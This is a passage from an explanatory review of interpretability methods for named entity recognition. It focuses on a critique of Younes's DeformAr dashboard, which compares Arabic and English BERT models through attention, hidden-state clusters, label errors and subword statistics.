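Other experiments by Jain and colleagues show when the extra work is worthwhile. They mislabelled football clubs as cities in 20 articles and planted random errors in 100 other documents. Influence was much better than simple measures, such as each example's loss, at finding the football errors, but slightly worse at finding the random ones. Influence between whole examples did nearly as well on the football errors.

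The method requires calculating the conditional probability of a few tags given the others, which is simple for a CRF but may not be for other models. It also takes a lot of storage. Jain and colleagues estimate that the standard English news dataset with a BERT-base model would need 240 gigabytes to cover every possible segment, or 9 gigabytes for single tokens.

### Is AllenNLP Interpret the only tool?

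Younes calls AllenNLP Interpret the only tool he knows of that adapts importance scores and input reduction to tasks like entity recognition. It may be the only ready-made tool that offers both, but it is not the only way to get importance scores for such tasks.

Güngör and colleagues had published their method, with code, five years before Younes's thesis. They also cite Villarroya, who adapted LIME to entity recognition in 2018, a year before AllenNLP Interpret appeared. More recently, *Can occlusion facilitate human understanding?* (Gomes, Braga and colleagues, 2024) evaluated occlusion-based explanations of entity recognition, and Silvestri and colleagues used Captum for the same task. Jain and colleagues, whom Younes cites, wrote in 2022 that interpretability work on such tasks mostly consisted of importance scores for token-level predictions.

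Younes gives the shortage of convenient software as a reason for leaving importance scores out of his framework. He is right that such software was slow to arrive. The PyPI page for an early version of one package that scores tokens for text classifiers lists entity recognition only as a planned feature. But Captum can already compute importance scores for any output value, including one tag at one position.

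### When a model writes the entities as text

A chatbot can do the same task by writing a list, such as "Sylvain: person; Brooklyn: location". It then produces no per-token tags, so the target has to be the probability of some of the words it writes.

When a left-to-right model labels a name like "Washington" in place, it can't use the words that come after the name. If it instead lists the names and their labels after the text, it has already processed the whole sentence, so a heat map for the word "person" can highlight clues on either side of the name.

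Each entry in the list involves several decisions, and it makes sense to score them separately. In "Brooklyn: location", the first token of the name reflects the decision to list Brooklyn at all, the token after the name shows where the model ends the name, and "location" gives the type. The later pieces of a name are less interesting, because once the model has written the first piece of "Sylvain", it mostly has to copy the rest.

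When the model writes "location", the word "Brooklyn" is already in its input twice, once in the sentence and once in the list. Removing either copy may change little because the other remains, as with "Superb" and "brilliant" in the film review. Removing both avoids this problem. Earlier entries can also affect later ones. If the model has just called Sylvain a location, that mistake may make it more likely to call Brooklyn one too.

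A token's score also depends on which word is used for the label. Suppose the model gives "person" a probability of 0.5 and "human" 0.4, and masking "is" changes these to 0.2 and 0.7. "Is" then scores 0.3 for the word "person", although the model is just as sure as before that Sylvain is a human being. Adding up the probabilities of all acceptable words for a type, or allowing only a fixed set of words, solves this.

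Missing names are harder to explain when the model generates a list. A labeller that misses "Brooklyn" still has a score for B-LOC at that position, but a list that omits Brooklyn has no token to explain. One can add the missing entry, "Brooklyn: location", and measure the probability the model gives it, or compare the probabilities of stopping and of writing "Brooklyn" at the point where the model ended its list.

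A list can also be ambiguous when the same name appears more than once. If a text mentions Washington the man and Washington the team, the entry "Washington: person" doesn't show which mention the model labelled, and a heat map may highlight both. Asking the model to copy out the sentence with a mark around each name avoids this, because each mention then has its own place in the output.

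## What did a comparison of Arabic and English entity recognition find?

Younes's thesis is an unusually detailed attempt to use these visualisations outside both English and classification. He built a dashboard called DeformAr to find out why BERT models recognise named entities less well in Arabic than in English, even though the Arabic model was pretrained on far more text.

| | Arabic | English |
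|---|---|---|
| Model | AraBERTv02 (base) | BERT-base, cased |
| Text for the first round of training | 77 GB | 16 GB |
| Tokeniser vocabulary | 64,000 | 30,000 |
| Labelled corpus | ANERCorp | CoNLL-2003 |
| Words for fine-tuning | 125,102 | 203,621 |
| Words for testing | 25,008 | 46,435 |
| Share of words that belong to names | 11.0% | 16.9% |

ANERCorp is a collection of Arabic news text that Benajiba and colleagues published in 2007. Younes used a later version standardised by CAMeL Lab, a research group at New York University Abu Dhabi. Both corpora mark people, locations, organisations and miscellaneous names. Both models have twelve layers with twelve attention heads each, and Younes fine-tuned them with the same settings for four passes through the training data.

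The size of the gap depends on the kind of name.

| F1 score for whole entities | Arabic | English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.909 | 0.926 | 0.017 |
| People | 0.856 | 0.960 | 0.104 |
| Miscellaneous | 0.674 | 0.807 | 0.133 |
| Organisations | 0.749 | 0.898 | 0.149 |
| All types | 0.833 | 0.913 | 0.080 |

The larger English corpus is an obvious possible explanation for the gap. To test this, Younes cut it to 93,214 words, with fewer name words than ANERCorp has (11,676 against 16,556). BERT's F1 score barely changed, falling from 0.913 to 0.911, so the amount of labelled text probably doesn't explain the gap. However, he warns that the smaller sample may happen to contain fewer labelling errors.

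### From the whole test set to one token

One tab of the dashboard compares the two languages in charts. Another puts a UMAP map of the final hidden states beside a scatter plot of any two token-level measures, and selecting dots in one plot highlights the same tokens in the other. A third tab shows one sentence with its correct and predicted tags, above two BertViz drawings of its attention before and after fine-tuning. The user can also pick a token, see how the training data labelled it, and list its other occurrences, ranked by how similar their hidden states are.

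These are the main token-level measures, apart from the number of subwords.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | −log of the probability given to the correct tag | 0.11 for a probability of 0.9; 4.6 for 0.01 |
| Confidence | The highest probability given to any tag | 0.9 if the model gives B-LOC 0.9 |
| Uncertainty | How evenly the probability spreads over the nine tags, from 0 to 1 | 1 if all nine tags are equally likely |
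| Ambiguity | How mixed the token's labels are in the training data | 0.90 for "European", with 15 I-ORG labels and 7 O labels |
| Label consistency | Share of the token's training labels that match its test label | 0.90 for "son of", if its test label is I-PER, as in 103 of 114 training cases |
| Silhouette | How much closer a hidden state is to those with its own tag than to those with the nearest other tag, from −1 to 1 | 0.6 if the average distances are 2 and 5 |

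The measures are more useful in combination. For instance, tokens with both high confidence and high loss are those the model confidently mislabelled. Loss and label consistency also depend on the correct labels, which attention maps don't use.

### How attention changed

To find the heads that fine-tuning changed most, Younes compared each head's attention tables before and after fine-tuning. For every test sentence, he turned each of the two tables into a list of weights and calculated the cosine similarity between the lists. He then averaged these similarities over the sentences to get one number for each of the 144 heads.

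The upper layers changed most in both models, and the changes were more widespread in English. In an example sentence, the Arabic head that changed most shifted its attention towards [SEP], while the English head that changed most shifted away from it. If a head attends to [SEP] when it is inactive, as Clark and colleagues proposed, the Arabic head became less active and the English one more active.

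So few sentences are weak evidence for that conclusion, and the method favours heads like these. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to [SEP] and 0.1 to "in", and after fine-tuning it gives the 0.1 to "Brooklyn" instead. The cosine similarity of (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1) is 0.99, so the head looks unchanged although it now attends to a different word. The similarity falls much only when a large weight moves, and in BERT the largest weights often go to [SEP]. Leaving out the special tokens and rescaling the other weights, as exBERT can, would make changes in attention between words easier to find.

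The wider spread of changes in English may also be due to more training. The English model had 63% more text in each of its four passes, so it probably went through more updates. Repeating the comparison with the model trained on the reduced English corpus would be fairer.

DeformAr has a second grid for the learned matrices that produce the queries, keys and values. The thesis calls these matrices "attention weights". Younes says each matrix is 64 by 64, but in BERT-base each head's matrices are 768 by 64. If the software compared 64 by 64 matrices, the grid covers only a twelfth of each full matrix.

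He didn't test any of these heads by intervening in the model, so the changes might have helped the tagging, harmed it or made no difference. One direct test would be to restore a head's original matrices in the fine-tuned model and count how many tags change.

### How the hidden states grouped

The evidence about hidden states is stronger because it covers the whole test set. Younes sorted the final hidden states into clusters with K-means, a standard method that needs to know only how many clusters to make. He used the full vectors, which avoids the distortions of a UMAP map, and then measured how well the clusters agreed with the correct labels:

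V-measure = 2hc / (h + c)

Homogeneity (h) is 1 if every cluster contains only one label, and completeness (c) is 1 if all tokens with the same label are in the same cluster. Putting every token in one cluster gives a completeness of 1 but a homogeneity of 0, so the V-measure is 0.

With three clusters, which should match B, I and O, the V-measure was 0.63 for Arabic and 0.85 for English. With nine clusters, one for each full tag, it fell by a third for Arabic, to 0.42, but only slightly for English, to 0.80.

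The cause is less clear. A single output layer calculates the tags from these hidden states, so a model that tags less accurately will usually have hidden states that match the labels less well. The low Arabic figures suggest that the problem starts before the output layer, but they don't show where. K-means may also have split the very large group of O tokens into several clusters, which lowers completeness even if the names are well separated. The dashboard lists homogeneity and completeness separately, so a user can check this. Wrong labels also reduce the agreement between clusters and labels, even when the model groups its tokens sensibly.

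Consistent with this, the silhouette scores were higher in English overall, and the Arabic score for I-MISC was below zero, meaning these tokens tended to lie closer to tokens with another tag than to each other. In both languages, the hidden states also matched the model's predicted tags slightly better than the correct ones. Younes suggests this could be a sign of overfitting, but it would also be expected of any model that computes its predictions from those hidden states.

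### Errors in the Arabic labels

ANERCorp follows a tagging convention in which every entity starts with a B tag. Younes found 126 entities in it that start with an I tag instead, as most entities do in the older convention of the original CoNLL-2003 data. The training data has 42 of them and the test data has 84, nearly 4% of the test entities. He found none in the converted version of the English corpus that he used.

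Strict scoring discards such entities, while lenient scoring treats the stray I tag as the start of an entity. The Arabic F1 score was 0.839 with strict scoring and 0.833 with lenient scoring, and the English scores were 0.916 and 0.913. The mixed conventions are a fault in the corpus, but they explain almost none of the gap between the languages.

Other faults may matter more. In a 2026 workshop paper about the same dashboard, Younes describes a dense cluster on the Arabic map that contained many errors. Looking up the tokens, he found words that appeared abruptly at sentence boundaries and had nothing to do with the rest of the sentence. A comparison with the original ANERCorp showed that they had moved there when the corpus was standardised. (A sentence break in the middle of a name would also leave its second half starting with I, so some of the 126 entities might have a similar origin.)

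The model tagged the displaced words with high confidence, but they had high loss and low or negative silhouette scores. A second group of words was labelled O where one would expect a name. The model also tagged these O, but with low confidence, and their hidden states lay close to those of names. An F1 score counts this second group as correct, so it gives no reason to examine them. This is the best argument for the dashboard, because the map helped identify words to check and the original corpus provided an independent way to check them.

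Other researchers have found similar faults without DeformAr. AlDuwais, Al-Khalifa and AlSalman (2024), who corrected the corpus in *CLEANANERCorp*, report that "West Bank" is labelled as a location in some sentences and as O in others. They also found sentences whose first word made no clear sense, which fits the displaced words. According to Younes, they changed 6.4% of the labels.

However, the English labels also contain many errors. For *CleanCoNLL*, Rücker and Akbik (2023) had two experts check 100 sentences and found about 10% of the names wrong or missing in the original CoNLL-2003. They chose only sentences on which versions of the corpus disagree, so the rate for the whole corpus should be lower. The two percentages measure different things, so we can't use them to tell which corpus is worse.

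The Arabic model found only 41% of the I-MISC tokens, one of its weakest results, although 82% of the tokens it tagged I-MISC were correct. Missing labels could explain the low recall. AlDuwais and colleagues found that many miscellaneous names in ANERCorp were labelled O, meaning not an entity, and a model trained on such data may learn to skip them. Fine-tuning the model on the corrected corpus and testing it on corrected labels would show how much of the low recall comes from labelling errors.

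### Are the errors confident ones?

The Arabic model's probabilities were less useful for spotting its mistakes than the English model's. For I-MISC, the Arabic model's average uncertainty was 0.24 even when it was right. The English model's uncertainty was usually close to zero when it was right and much higher when it was wrong.

Younes also uses a heat map to show which wrong tags each model chose with high confidence. In Arabic, the dark cells mostly involve names the model missed or confusion between the first and later words of a person's name. In English, they involve organisations confused with locations and ordinary words tagged as names.

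But each cell adds up the confidence of all the errors of one kind, so a cell can be dark because that error is common. A hundred errors with a confidence of 0.5 add up to 50, while forty errors with a confidence of 0.99 add up to less than 40. The heat map is a reasonable guide to which errors matter most overall, but a reader needs the average for each cell to find the most confident errors.

### The English text had more subwords

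Much of the research that Younes reviews blames tokenisers for poor results in Arabic. In his data, the tokeniser split English more.

| Tokens per word | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| First word of a location (B-LOC) | 1.16 | 1.78 |
| Later words of a person's name (I-PER) | about 1.5 | 2.34 |
| Words outside names (O) | 1.07 | 1.25 |

How much a tokeniser splits words depends on how well it suits the language. AraBERT's tokeniser was made for Arabic and has twice as many vocabulary entries as BERT's. In BertViz, the English names would be spread over more rows than the Arabic ones.

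Splitting can also increase ambiguity, because only the first piece of each word carries a label and different words can share a first piece. The English training data contains 23,623 different words but only 11,243 different first pieces, a drop of 52%. The drop in Arabic is 21%. Different English words therefore share a labelled piece more often, and ambiguity rose more in English. English still scored better, so the number of splits can't be the main reason for the gap. Splitting can still cause trouble for particular Arabic names, and Arabic pieces may help the model less than English ones, which a token count doesn't measure.

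Words missing from the fine-tuning data don't explain the gap in any simple way either. They made up 38.2% of the distinct words in the Arabic test data and 38.9% in the English. But for most kinds of name the Arabic rate was higher, especially for miscellaneous names and the later words of organisation names. In Arabic, "and Bahrain" is written as one word, so a familiar name can count as new when something is attached to it.

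Younes also reports that ANERCorp has a more varied vocabulary. Distinct words make up 21.8% of its text, against 10.9% of the English text. Part of that difference comes from length, because longer texts repeat more words. But length doesn't explain all of it, since ANERCorp has more distinct words in total (32,714 against 27,316) despite being much shorter.

### Too many differences at once

The comparison can't isolate the effect of language, because almost everything else differs too:

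- The English articles come from one news agency, Reuters, while the Arabic ones come from many outlets in different countries.
- Locations are the most common type of name in the Arabic training data, but people are the most common in the test data. The English corpus is more balanced.
- The English model can use capital letters to spot names, and Arabic has none.
- AraBERT's larger vocabulary adds about 26 million parameters, although the thesis lists both models at 110 million.

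Some of these would be easy to test. Fine-tuning an English model on text without capitals would show how much it relies on them. Using one multilingual model for both languages would remove most of the differences between the models, though not those between the corpora. Younes chose one model and one corpus per language so he could study them in depth, and he treats the correlations between his measures as signs of a relationship rather than proof of a cause. The small gap for locations is a reason not to blame Arabic in general. Arabic locations are mostly single words that recur often and have fairly consistent labels, and the Arabic model does nearly as well on locations as the English one.

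DeformAr leaves out importance scores partly because convenient software is scarce. Another reason, which Younes gives in the workshop paper, is that methods such as LIME and SHAP are difficult to adapt reliably to labelling tasks. He prefers evidence from the model's behaviour. The dashboard can therefore show that the model confidently missed a name and which other tokens had similar hidden states, but not which words in the sentence led it to label the name O. Occlusion would be simple to add, with the score for the correct tag as its target.

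The counts of faulty labels, unseen words and subwords are the safest results, because anyone with the corpora and tokenisers can repeat them. In these two models, the English hidden states match their labels better than the Arabic ones do, but this may not hold for other Arabic and English models. The attention results are best treated as ideas for experiments.

There seems to be no independent replication or detailed critique of the comparison yet. The workshop paper uses the same Arabic model and corpus but does not cover English. In it, Younes cautions against assuming that the findings hold for all Arabic models. He plans to extend the work to other languages and to cleaned versions of ANERCorp.
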